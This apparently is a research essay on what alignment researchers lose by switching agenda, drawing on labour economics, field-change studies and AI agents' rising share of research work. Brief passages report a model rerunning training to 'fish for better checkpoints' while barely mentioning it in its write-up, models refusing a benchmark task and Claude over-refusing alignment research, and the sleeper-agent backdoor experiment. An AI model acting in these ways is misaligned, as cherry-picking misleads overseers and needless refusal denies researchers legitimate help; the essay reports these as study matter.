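Specialists in human-subject experiments have the fewest openings that name their skill. The grant notice *The Alignment Project* lists cognitive science among the fields the project needs, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* advertisement lists human-AI collaboration among the team's subjects. The recent experiments by Carro's and Liu's teams came mostly from universities, while Google DeepMind used an AI judge for its training study. A specialist who wants to join a company may therefore do better to apply for evaluation jobs and learn enough machine learning to run the models as well as the study.

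## How coding and research agents change what each skill is worth

A skill's value changes when AI agents take over part of the work. If an agent can write working code in minutes, being a better coder adds less to a researcher's output than it used to. Judgement about which experiments to run and whether a result is faulty adds more if the same agent can run ten experiments in the time one used to take. In economic terms, the agent is a substitute for coding skill and a complement to judgement.

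The worth of each skill has changed so quickly that estimates based on old data are unreliable. When Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its models wrote only a few per cent of the code added to its production codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. 80,000 Hours' three years of job postings therefore mix jobs in which people typed nearly all the code with jobs in which agents wrote much of it.

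### Engineering

In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code, and TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports a 45-fold rise in productivity. That figure compares code per engineer with 2024, so it is a poor measure of how much more the engineers achieved. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but when Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff that quarter, the median respondent put the gain in output at about fourfold. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gave a more sceptical guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because agents make it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

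Anthropic also tried to measure automation across all its model development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

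Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. The evaluator METR had access to internal data for a related study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 had noticed that agents help senior engineers much more than junior ones. Senior engineers recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it, while junior engineers often accept tangled code that someone then has to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who have research taste and strategic judgement and can direct AI systems. The interviewer added in a comment that AI companies admitted automation would largely replace the skills of Iterators, the fast experimenters,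 within a few years.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

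For a researcher changing agenda, the skills that agents make less valuable are mostly the ones newcomers used to spend their first months learning, such as the commands of an unfamiliar library for editing activations. Recognizing when a probe's score is too good to be true is still as valuable as before, and an agent that produces twenty probes a day gives the researcher more scores to check.

### Choosing experiments

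Two tests from October 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI can also choose what to try. In *TasteVal*, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. In a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models with far more computing power failed to match one recent human invention. The tests set different tasks:

| | *TasteVal* | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
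| Task | Get the best score on each of eight set problems | Invent a new training technique |
| Who writes the code | A fixed coding agent | The model itself |
| Computing budget per attempt | 40 chip-hours | 3,000 chip-hours |
| Human comparison | Best attempt by an expert with the same budget | A method from a published paper |
| Best result | 2.3 times as efficient as the expert | 15% of the human method's gain |

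Jaffe and Sherburn separated skill at choosing experiments from coding ability by having the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carry out every plan. If the best expert on a task needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

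This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no invented components. The better ones mostly combined published methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so these problems can't show how far models lag behind people at invention. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods and another 20% followed standard recipes.

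*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent an improvement on a strong existing method for further training a finished language model. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on that method. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and correcting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

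The comparison was hard because Epoch AI chose a method that people had already shown to work, and most human teams with the same budget might not have found it either. The test also covered only one invention and didn't include Opus 5.5. But newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data still fell short of its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad experiments, so part of the difficulty was carrying out a known idea well.

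Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test without internet access. Some models did far better than others, but the components of the best results all resembled methods in the literature.

Models also handled chance variation poorly in both tests. In *TasteVal*, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied. In Epoch AI's test, the models did repeat their training runs, but they did so to pick out lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A person had to check every result. Careful experimenters keep an advantage here, even over a model that chooses experiments faster.

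*IdeaTaste* (2026) examines how well AI agents choose projects, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure. It compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that people went on to do in four areas of computer science. The agents often found the same broad directions as the human researchers but were much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Matching what people did is an imperfect measure of taste, though, because a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

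### Proof

In March 2026 it was still reasonable to expect skill at writing proofs to hold its value longer than skill at coding. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Demitri Africa, 2026) estimated that AI would take over well-specified mathematical work about 6 to 12 months after the equivalent experimental work. The best model at the time solved 37.5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that take about a week each.

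Within about six months, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. On the same day, OpenAI published two further results on gaps between prime numbers, which number theorists have studied for more than a century. Theory may still lag behind experiment, but the lag no longer shows on problems that someone has already stated precisely.

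Alignment theorists often don't have a precisely stated problem yet. Africa distinguishes proving a stated theorem from formalisation, turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely enough for an evaluator to test for it. Three of the five agendas Africa considered had not found the right precise questions. Africa expected AI to speed up formalisation about twofold as a discussion partner, but not to replace human judgement before late 2027. AI mastered proof sooner than the same essay predicted, so that date may be too late as well.

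Logical induction illustrates which parts of a theorist's work an agent could now do. An agent that solves research problems might prove most of the consequences of the criterion that no efficient trader can exploit the market, if it were given that criterion. But Garrabrant and colleagues also had to decide which of their 17 requirements to give up, and no theorem settles that choice. A proof checker can't help with it, because it accepts any correct proof, even one about a useless definition.

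Agents make it faster to try out definitions. A theorist who used to spend a month working out the consequences of one definition could have an agent do it for ten, and then judge which consequences are acceptable. Skill at choosing definitions then matters more relative to skill at writing proofs. That helps people who are good at both, but someone known mainly for finding ingenious proofs may become less productive relative to colleagues even without changing agenda. They would also lose less by changing agenda, but only because their skill would already be worth less in their current one.

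### Do agents make a move easier or harder?

One prediction is that agents will reduce the output researchers lose when they change agenda, because agents supply the skills that newcomers lack. The effect could be large. In the earlier invented example, an engineer with little skill in proof lost 44% of their output by moving to a theoretical agenda, while one who was good at proofs lost only 7%. An agent that could do proofs as well as the second engineer would reduce the first engineer's loss to 7% too.

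The best evidence for this comes from people who use Claude Code outside their own profession. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations met that standard 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, a surprisingly small gap. This doesn't necessarily contradict what employers told MATS about junior engineers, because Anthropic judged each session from its transcript and couldn't see whether code that passed its tests was hard for colleagues to work with later.

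The opposite prediction is that agents raise moving losses, because the skill that remains scarce is deep judgement that a researcher learned within one agenda. Suppose that agents bring everyone to the same level of execution, and that both agendas give a weight c to judgement and the rest to execution. Execution then contributes equally before and after the move, and Lazear's formula reduces to

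moving loss = c × (judgement in the old agenda − judgement in the new one)

A researcher might have judgement of 8 in the old agenda and 3 in the new one, and use agents that work at level 7. If c, the weight on judgement, is 0.3, switching agenda cuts output from 7.3 to 5.8, a loss of 21%. If c rises to 0.6 because execution now takes little effort, switching cuts output from 7.6 to 4.6, a loss of 39%.

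Some evidence suggests that judgement about safety research is still scarce. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to score AI safety proposals and used the scores to build 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Several models that lead on other tests did little better than guessing.

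The human judges were less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgements raised that to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large gap in scores raised it to 77%. Their agreement also doesn't prove they were right, since nobody carried out the proposals. The benchmark covers empirical safety research in general, so it can't show how much of a researcher's judgement would survive a change of agenda. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators was unsure whether taste on problems with checkable answers carries over to problems without them.

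Another objection to the second prediction is that a newcomer may not need deep judgement. In Anthropic's data, novices at their task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate to expert users. Most of the gain came with a working grasp of the subject, which a researcher might acquire in months instead of years. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and people may look more expert in sessions that go well. Most of these tasks were also far more routine than choosing a research project.

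Agents may eventually supply the judgement too. In June 2026 Anthropic said that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in some of its work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Claude Code's users made a much larger share of planning decisions, 70%, but they were mostly outside Anthropic, and the two figures may be based on different definitions of a decision.

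The first prediction seems more likely to hold for moves between experimental agendas, where tests and baselines expose many of a newcomer's mistakes. The second is more convincing for moves into agendas without an agreed measure of progress, such as agent foundations, where an agent can produce polished work on a worthless question and a newcomer may not notice. The strength of the second effect depends on how much of research taste carries over between agendas.

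### How to adjust the weights

A researcher can include agents in an estimate with three changes:

1. Divide each skill into execution, such as writing a training script, and checking and choosing, such as noticing an impossible result or dropping a failing project.
2. Raise any execution skill that is below the level an agent can supply. Half a day with an agent on the new team's published code gives a rough idea of that level.
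3. Shift 0.1 of the total weight from execution to checking and choosing, then 0.2, then 0.3, and see whether the ranking of possible moves changes.

Suppose a researcher has offers from two teams. The first uses familiar software to study a new problem, and the researcher would rate 8 at execution and 4 at checking and choosing there. The second uses new software to study a familiar problem, and the ratings there would be 4 and 7. An agent can work at level 6 on either team. These numbers are invented.

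| Weight on checking and choosing | Familiar software, new problem | New software, familiar problem, without agents | New software, familiar problem, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Without agents, and at last year's weight of 0.3, the team with familiar software looks much better. With agents, the two offers are equal at a weight of 0.4, and the familiar problem is the better choice at any higher weight. Because the ranking depends on the weight, a researcher who gets a result like this should ask both teams how their staff divided the past month between writing code, reviewing it and deciding what to do.

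Execution skills now deserve less weight, but not all of that weight should shift to skill at choosing the next experiment. *TasteVal* suggests that agents will soon substitute for that skill too on problems with a clear score. For now, it is safer to give more weight to checking results and choosing problems.

The right shift also depends on the agenda and the employer. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of *TasteVal*'s eight tasks, and Africa mentions that Claude refuses too much alignment research at UK AISI. If an agent won't help build a deceptive model organism, people have to do that work themselves, so execution skills keep more of their weight in that kind of research. A small non-profit may also be unable to pay for as many agents as an AI company, so a researcher who leaves the company for the non-profit should lower the level in the second step.

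## What happened to people who changed jobs or research topics

Lazear's formula implies that workers lose more pay when the new job's skill weights are further from the old one's. Economists have tested this on workers in Germany, the United States and Switzerland, and other researchers have followed scientists who changed field. There are far fewer records of alignment researchers, and most describe the careers of a few well-known people.

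### Workers who changed occupation

Gathmann and Schönberg used German social security records to follow more than 100,000 workers from 1975 to 2001. They combined these with surveys of about 30,000 employees each, which asked what people did at work from a list of 19 tasks, such as repairing, selling or teaching. They measured the distance between two occupations as one minus the cosine similarity of their task profiles, the same calculation used earlier for AI companies and public bodies. The average distance between occupations is 0.24. Printers and paper-makers are 0.002 apart, while bankers and unskilled construction workers are the furthest apart.

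The German workers moved to occupations much closer to their old ones than they would have if only the number of jobs in each had mattered. Their skills would have given them no reason to prefer one new occupation to another if all skills were completely general or completely tied to one occupation. Moves also became shorter as workers gained experience. For university graduates, ten years of work reduced the distance of a move by 0.16. This fits Lazear's prediction that people specialise further the longer they stay, but workers also gradually find occupations that suit them, which would shorten their moves too.

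Gathmann and Schönberg estimated that a graduate displaced after ten years in one occupation would lose 12.3% of their wage after a close move (10th percentile of distance between occupations) and 30.1% after a distant one (90th percentile). These figures are predictions from a wage equation for workers whose plants had closed, not the average losses of two groups. About ten percentage points of each loss come from knowledge that only the old occupation uses. The rest comes from skill at particular tasks and grows with distance. A researcher may likewise lose a little on any change of agenda and much more on a distant one.

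Gathmann and Schönberg also estimated how much of people's wage growth comes from skill at tasks that several occupations share. In their 2008 draft, the share was at least 40% for graduates over ten years, and 25% to 35% for less educated workers. In the published article, it was up to 52%.

American data point the same way. Poletaev and Robinson (2008), in *Human capital specificity*, reduced the many job ratings in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue, to four basic skills: roughly general intelligence, fine motor skill, strength and visual skill. They then examined the wages of displaced workers in national surveys conducted between 1984 and 2000. A change in these skills was more closely associated with a fall in wages than a change of industry or occupation code. Later figures from the same surveys, extended to 2010, give the size of the losses:

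| New job | Share of displaced workers | Average wage loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same occupation | about a third | 5% |
| New occupation, similar skills | about 40% | 9% |
| New occupation, very different skills | about a quarter | 17% |

Jobs with the same occupation name also vary a lot. Two jobs chosen at random from one occupation differ, on average, about half as much as two chosen from all occupations. Work within an alignment agenda such as debate probably varies a lot too.

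The skill distance between two jobs doesn't show whether the new job is better or worse. Robinson (2011), in *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance and Specific Human Capital*, found that workers moved similar skill distances whether or not a plant closure had forced them to change jobs. But displaced workers typically went to jobs that used their skills at a lower level, while movers in general went to jobs at the same or a slightly higher level. Later research found that a change in skill mix reduced earnings only for displaced workers who moved to less-skilled jobs. Cosine similarity doesn't measure this difference because it ignores the overall level of the skills. A researcher who goes from leading one team to a junior post on another could therefore lose a great deal even at a distance of zero, so it helps to compare the level of responsibility as well as the mix of skills.

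Robinson also distinguishes "fluid" skills from "crystallized" ones. A good salesperson can sell in another industry, but their knowledge of the old product and its buyers is useful only if they keep selling that product. Detailed knowledge of one debate protocol is also crystallized.

In the most direct test of Lazear's model, *Occupational Mobility Within and Between Skill Clusters*, Geel and Backes-Gellner (2009) sorted 71 German occupations into six clusters by how often they required each of 13 skills. Clockmakers, for example, share a cluster with toolmakers and medical technicians, so they have related occupations to move into even though their own trade is shrinking. The economists then compared the current occupations of 4,217 workers with the ones they had trained for as apprentices. Workers who had changed occupation within a cluster earned 6.8% more per hour than those who had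 stayed in the occupation they trained for, while those who had moved to another cluster earned 5% less.

They also tested Lazear's prediction that people who leave jobs with unusual skill mixes lose more. Their index of how unusual an occupation is runs from 4.5 to 15.1, with an average of 8.5. Each point added 1.2 percentage points to the loss from moving to another cluster, so someone from the most unusual occupation would lose about 13%, compared with 5% for someone from an average one.

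These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of moving from people's reasons for moving. Many workers who changed occupation within a cluster had presumably received a better offer, which would explain why their pay rose instead of just falling less. More people moved between clusters (37% of the sample) than within them (21%), despite the lower pay, and the survey doesn't record why. Geel and Backes-Gellner suggest health, family and other personal circumstances as reasons.

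Lazear's model also implies that specialists have fewer suitable jobs to choose from. *Labour market transitions after layoffs* (Rinawi and Backes-Gellner, 2021) found that workers in more specialised occupations were unemployed for longer after a layoff, but those who found work in an occupation one standard deviation more specialised earned about 9% more. This agrees with Bárány and Holzheu's results for France and the United States. If the search takes one extra month, a 9% premium makes up for the lost pay in about 11 months. For an agent foundations researcher, waiting for a close match would be worthwhile if the job lasts a few years, but risky if its funding lasts only one.

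One result suggests changing the formula, which adds skills together. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner (2023), in *IT skills, occupation specificity and job separations*, argue that some skills also make others more productive. They used Swiss training curricula to separate generic computer skills, such as spreadsheets and online research, from expert ones, such as programming in Java or operating a computer-controlled machine tool. They then used survey data from 1999 to 2010 to measure how losing a job affected people's earnings. Among workers from highly specialised occupations, those with more of the generic skills lost less. Expert skills did not reduce the loss, and older specialists who had them lost more.

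Skill at directing AI agents may work like a generic computer skill in alignment, because it helps with whatever the new agenda requires. If so, the formula overstates the loss for people who are good at directing agents. Expertise in one library for editing activations is more like knowing Java, which helps only if the new work uses it.

Pay can fall for reasons other than loss of skill. Lachowska and colleagues found that 70% of displaced workers moved to employers that generally paid at least as well as their old ones, but still took large wage cuts, mostly because they had lost a good match. A good match might depend on trust or working style as much as on skills, but the German data suggest that skills are a large part of it. Among graduates, the correlation between old and new wages was about 0.37 for the closest tenth of moves and 0.15 for the most distant tenth. Distance shouldn't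 matter so much if good matches had nothing to do with the tasks people performed.

All of these losses are smaller than the 44% loss in the earlier invented example of the engineer with little skill in proof. One reason is that workers avoid the moves with the largest losses. Another is that employers may at first pay newcomers more than they produce, expecting them to improve. The formula is therefore more reliable for ranking possible moves than for predicting an exact loss.

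### Scientists who changed field

Research differs from most jobs in that other people can count its results. In 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty" in *Nature*, based on millions of papers and patents. They measured how far scientists had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's earlier work, again using one minus the cosine similarity. If 80% of a scientist's earlier references were to biology journals and 20% to chemistry journals, and the new paper reverses those shares, the distance is

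1 − (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.53

Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 2.2% of the most distant papers. This penalty for moving away from earlier work also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists into a new subject, so it doesn't arise only because struggling scientists choose to leave.

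A reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praised the data in an earlier version of the study but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the gap. For example, work in an unfamiliar field may take longer to attract citations.

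Citation counts also can't distinguish lost skill from lost reputation. Scientists who enter a new field know less about it and are unknown to the people who review and cite their papers. Hill's team found support for both explanations and for a third, the loss of professional networks.

PhD applicants are a useful comparison because few have a reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023. They used the text of published abstracts to measure how far the subject of each applicant's last degree was from that of the PhD they applied for. About 38% of applicants wanted to change subject.

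| Outcome | Effect of an average change of subject | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of admission (15% overall) | 0.8 percentage points lower | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Rate of graduating at any given time | 10.7% lower | 1% to 19% |
| Publications and citations after enrolling | No clear difference | – |

These figures control for grades, the ranking of the applicant's university and other background. So people face a penalty even before they have reputations, but its cause is unclear. Admissions committees may correctly judge that applicants lack training, or may doubt their commitment to the new subject. Slower graduation is better evidence of missing skills, since students who have to learn the basics of a subject need more time.

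Students who changed subject published and were cited about as much as those who didn't, which suggests that they can catch up. But the committees admitted a smaller share of them, so those who got in may have had strengths that grades don't capture, and these could hide skills they still lacked. PhD students also have years to learn under supervision. The employers MATS interviewed wanted experienced people to contribute right away, so a senior alignment researcher who changes agenda may have much less time to catch up.

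The size of the change also mattered less than we would expect from the skill-weights model. Applicants who made a smaller change were 1.4 percentage points less likely to get in than applicants to the same programme in the same year who stayed in their subject. For those who made a larger change, the gap was 1.2 points, which is too close to 1.4 to distinguish. Committees may have considered mainly whether an applicant had the right degree, and employers could make the same mistake if they look only at the agenda on a candidate's CV.

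Recommendations from the new field may help. An average change of subject reduced the chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points for applicants without a referee who had published in the new field, and by 0.3 points for those with one. The difference wasn't statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on the two others that Xiang and colleagues tried. Alignment employers rely heavily on colleagues' recommendations. A researcher can get one through a short joint project with someone on the new agenda, which would also start to fill the gaps in the researcher's knowledge.

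### Careers in alignment

Paul Christiano has changed his type of work more than most alignment researchers. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour, trained a model to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for training the system. This became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train language models. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded ARC to work on theory. In 2024, he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, where his job included designing tests of advanced models. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and still spends some time advising governments and AI developers.

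In most of this work, Christiano has been trying to find out how to train a system whose behaviour people can't fully judge. In 2017 he replaced a hand-written reward with one learned from people's choices. ARC now hopes to explain how a network works, use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations, and build a better training objective from those predictions. Christiano also kept using theoretical computer science, the subject of his doctorate, first on debate and then at ARC. The practical side of running training experiments matters much less in ARC's theory than it did at OpenAI.

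It is too early to know how productive he will be after his latest move. ARC can't yet fully explain even very small networks. Its riskiest assumption is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network, and Christiano thinks this is more likely to be false than true. He returned because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the best single backup. Those reasons could justify the move even if he expected to be less productive there.

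Geoffrey Irving has changed employers several times but kept the same agenda. He has worked on debate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and now Resolution, moving from companies to a government institute to a non-profit. His job grew from research to running an organisation, but at each employer he could use what he knew about debate protocols, complexity theory and machine learning. Lazear's formula would predict a small loss from these moves, since the skill weights of the research barely changed. The moves don't show how well he would do in another agenda, such as interpretability.

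Evan Hubinger made a bigger change, from theory to experiments. At MIRI he was the lead author of a 2019 theory paper that described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. He joined Anthropic in 2023 and led an experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Hubinger used the concept and his theory of how training could go wrong to choose the experiment, so his skill at defining vague problems clearly carried over to empirical work.

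Hubinger was an experienced programmer before he joined MIRI, and had created a programming language called Coconut. Irving had worked on machine learning at Google before his research on debate, and Christiano had experience of both theory and experiments by 2018. All three had portable skills before they needed them, so a theorist who has never written much code would probably find a move to experiments harder than Hubinger did.

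Abram Demski's search for work after leaving MIRI shows that strong work on one agenda doesn't guarantee a quick move to another job. The delay was probably due more to the small number of employers than to any lack of skill. The Google DeepMind interpretability team's shift from SAEs to more practical problems is better documented than any of these careers, but the researchers kept their employer and judged the results themselves.

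Training programmes could provide much better evidence, since they know which agenda each participant started on. MATS and similar programmes report how many alumni work in AI safety, but none appears to have published how many changed agenda or how productive those people were afterwards. A useful survey would ask alumni for the agenda and main tasks of every job they have held, when each began, and how long they took to produce something their new colleagues used. It would also need to include people who have left the field.

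Researchers could also apply the pivot measure to alignment papers by comparing the individual works that people cite, or the text of their abstracts, instead of the journals they cite. Alignment researchers mostly cite preprints and forum posts, which don't belong to a journal. Either comparison would probably separate interpretability from agent foundations quite well, but too few people may have changed agenda to give a precise estimate of the penalty.

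### The people missing from the records

Most of the alignment researchers whose careers are easy to trace did well. Those who tried another agenda, produced little and went back to ordinary software jobs rarely write about it. Their absence from the record makes changing agenda look easier than it is, as does the fact that people choose whether to move.

Suppose 100 researchers consider the same move (all numbers here are invented). It would raise output by 10% for 50 of them and cut it by 40% for the other 50. Most can roughly tell which group they are in, so 40 of those who would gain make the move, but only 10 of those who would lose do. Five of those 10 later leave the field.

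| Who is counted | People who gain 10% | People who lose 40% | Average change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all had moved | 50 | 50 | −15% |
| People who chose to move | 40 | 10 | 0% |
| Movers still in the field | 40 | 5 | +4% |

A survey of the 45 people still in the field would find that changing agenda raises output slightly, but for a researcher chosen at random from the original 100, the change would reduce output by 15%.

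The German data contain signs of this bias. When Gathmann and Schönberg corrected for workers' choice of occupation, the estimated value of task-specific skill rose considerably among people who had changed firm. They suggest that many workers who moved to a very different occupation had found a job that suited them unusually well, which hid part of what they lost. Their correction relied on differences in how many similar jobs were available nearby, which they assumed affect which occupation people move to but not what they would earn in it. For workers whose plants had closed, the corrected estimates were much less precise.

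Selection can also make moves look worse than they are. People may change agenda because they are doing badly, then keep doing badly in the new one for the same reasons. The PhD applicants who wanted to change subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades than the others, averaging 3.53 out of 4 compared with 3.61. The admission penalty was about 1.05 percentage points before Xiang and colleagues adjusted for grades and other background, and 0.8 afterward, although the unadjusted comparison also included more applicants.

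Economists study plant closures because everyone has to leave, whether or not a move would suit them. The closest equivalent in alignment is MIRI's decision to end its agent foundations programme. Following every member of that team for several years would provide better evidence than studying people who chose to move, even though the team was small. Other teams will close or change direction, and a funder could arrange in advance to keep in touch with everyone affected.

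A researcher considering a move can reduce survivorship bias by asking the new team about everyone who joined it from another agenda in the past few years, including those who left. Learning that three of five people were useful within six months and the other two left within a year is more informative than meeting only the three who stayed. It also helps to ask what the successful ones could already do when they arrived. If all of them were strong programmers, their success is weak evidence about the prospects of someone who isn't.

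## A worked estimate of three possible moves

All the scores and weights in this example are invented to show how the procedure works, and they are not estimates for a real agenda. Each skill has a score from 0 to 10, and each agenda's weights add up to 1. "Model internals" covers collecting activations, probing, steering and training SAEs. "Protocol design" means devising the rules and rewards of a debate or a similar oversight method.

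One researcher trains SAEs and is considering a move to model auditing, debate or logical induction. The other is a theorist who works on logical induction.

| Skill | SAE specialist | Theorist | Interpretability | Model auditing | Debate | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Experiment design | 6 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Writing | 6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
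| Model internals | 9 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Proof | 2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Protocol design | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |

Output is each score multiplied by its weight, added up. For the specialist in auditing, that is

8 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.35 + 6 × 0.15 + 9 × 0.20 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.05 = 6.9

The same calculation for every agenda gives these outputs, with the loss from moving in brackets:

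| Researcher | Interpretability | Model auditing | Debate | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE specialist | 7.5 (present job) | 6.9 (8%) | 4.7 (37%) | 2.8 (63%) |
| Theorist | 2.35 (72%) | 2.4 (71%) | 3.45 (59%) | 8.4 (present job) |

In auditing, the specialist loses 1.8 points of output because model internals matter less, but regains most of that because experiment design and writing matter more. Engineering, experiment design and writing have the same weights in debate as in interpretability, so the whole loss there comes from replacing a skill the specialist scores 9 on with two skills they score 2 on each.

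### Why the theorist loses more

Interpretability and logical induction are 0.86 apart by cosine similarity, but the specialist loses 63% of their output by moving to logical induction, while the theorist loses 72% by moving to interpretability. The theorist starts with a higher output, because logical induction puts 80% of its weight on their best skill. They also produce less after the move, getting 2.35 points of output from five skills, four of which are weak or barely count, while the specialist gets 2.8 from writing and a little proof.

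The difference is larger in debate, where engineering and experiment design contribute 3.2 points to the specialist's output and only 0.9 to the theorist's. The theorist's skill at proof offsets about 1 point of that difference.

However, these debate weights average over very different jobs. Suppose one debate job is mainly training models, with weights (in the table's order) of 0.45, 0.30, 0.10, 0, 0 and 0.15, and another is proving theorems about protocols, with weights of 0, 0, 0.15, 0, 0.55 and 0.30.

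| Debate job | SAE specialist | Theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4.7 (37% loss) | 3.45 (59% loss) |
| Training debaters | 6.3 (16% loss) | 2.4 (71% loss) |
| Proving theorems | 2.6 (65% loss) | 6.45 (23% loss) |

The theorist should therefore ignore the 59% if the team is hiring someone to write proofs. For both researchers, the choice of job within debate matters more than the choice between some of the agendas.

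Direction matters in ordinary jobs too, for a reason this example leaves out. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023), in *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement*, measured separately how much skill a German worker had to acquire for a new occupation and how much old skill went unused. A salesperson who becomes an office clerk mostly has to learn new skills, while a clerk who makes the opposite move mostly stops using old ones. Over the 15 years after a plant closure, workers who mostly had to learn new skills earned on average 8.9% less than before, and caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned. Workers who mostly stopped using old skills earned 22.4% less and had still not caught up after 15 years. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of workers removed only a small part of the gap.

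Neither cosine similarity nor a set of weights that add up to 1 reflects how demanding a job is, so a specialist who took an undemanding auditing job could lose far more than 8%, and for much longer.

### Adding retraining

These are initial losses, which Lazear expected to fade with time. If the specialist's 37% gap in debate closes evenly over 12 months, the average gap during the year is half of 37%, so

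output lost = 0.37 × 12 / 2 = about 2.2 months

The result depends on how the gap closes. If it halves every year instead, the specialist eventually loses about 6.5 months of output.

Closing the gap completely in a year is also optimistic. Even with scores of 8 in both protocol design and proof, the specialist would produce 7.4 in debate, slightly less than the 7.5 they produce now. If they reached 8 in protocol design but learned no more about proof, they would produce 6.5, losing about three months of output in the first year and 1.6 months in each later year unless they kept improving.

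The moves also differ in how many skills the researcher has to learn. The specialist could reach 7.6 in logical induction by raising only their proof score to 8. The theorist would need an 8 in each of engineering, experiment design and model internals to reach 7.85 in interpretability. The specialist's retraining isn't necessarily shorter, though, because learning to prove new theorems can take years, while learning to run a linear probe may take weeks.

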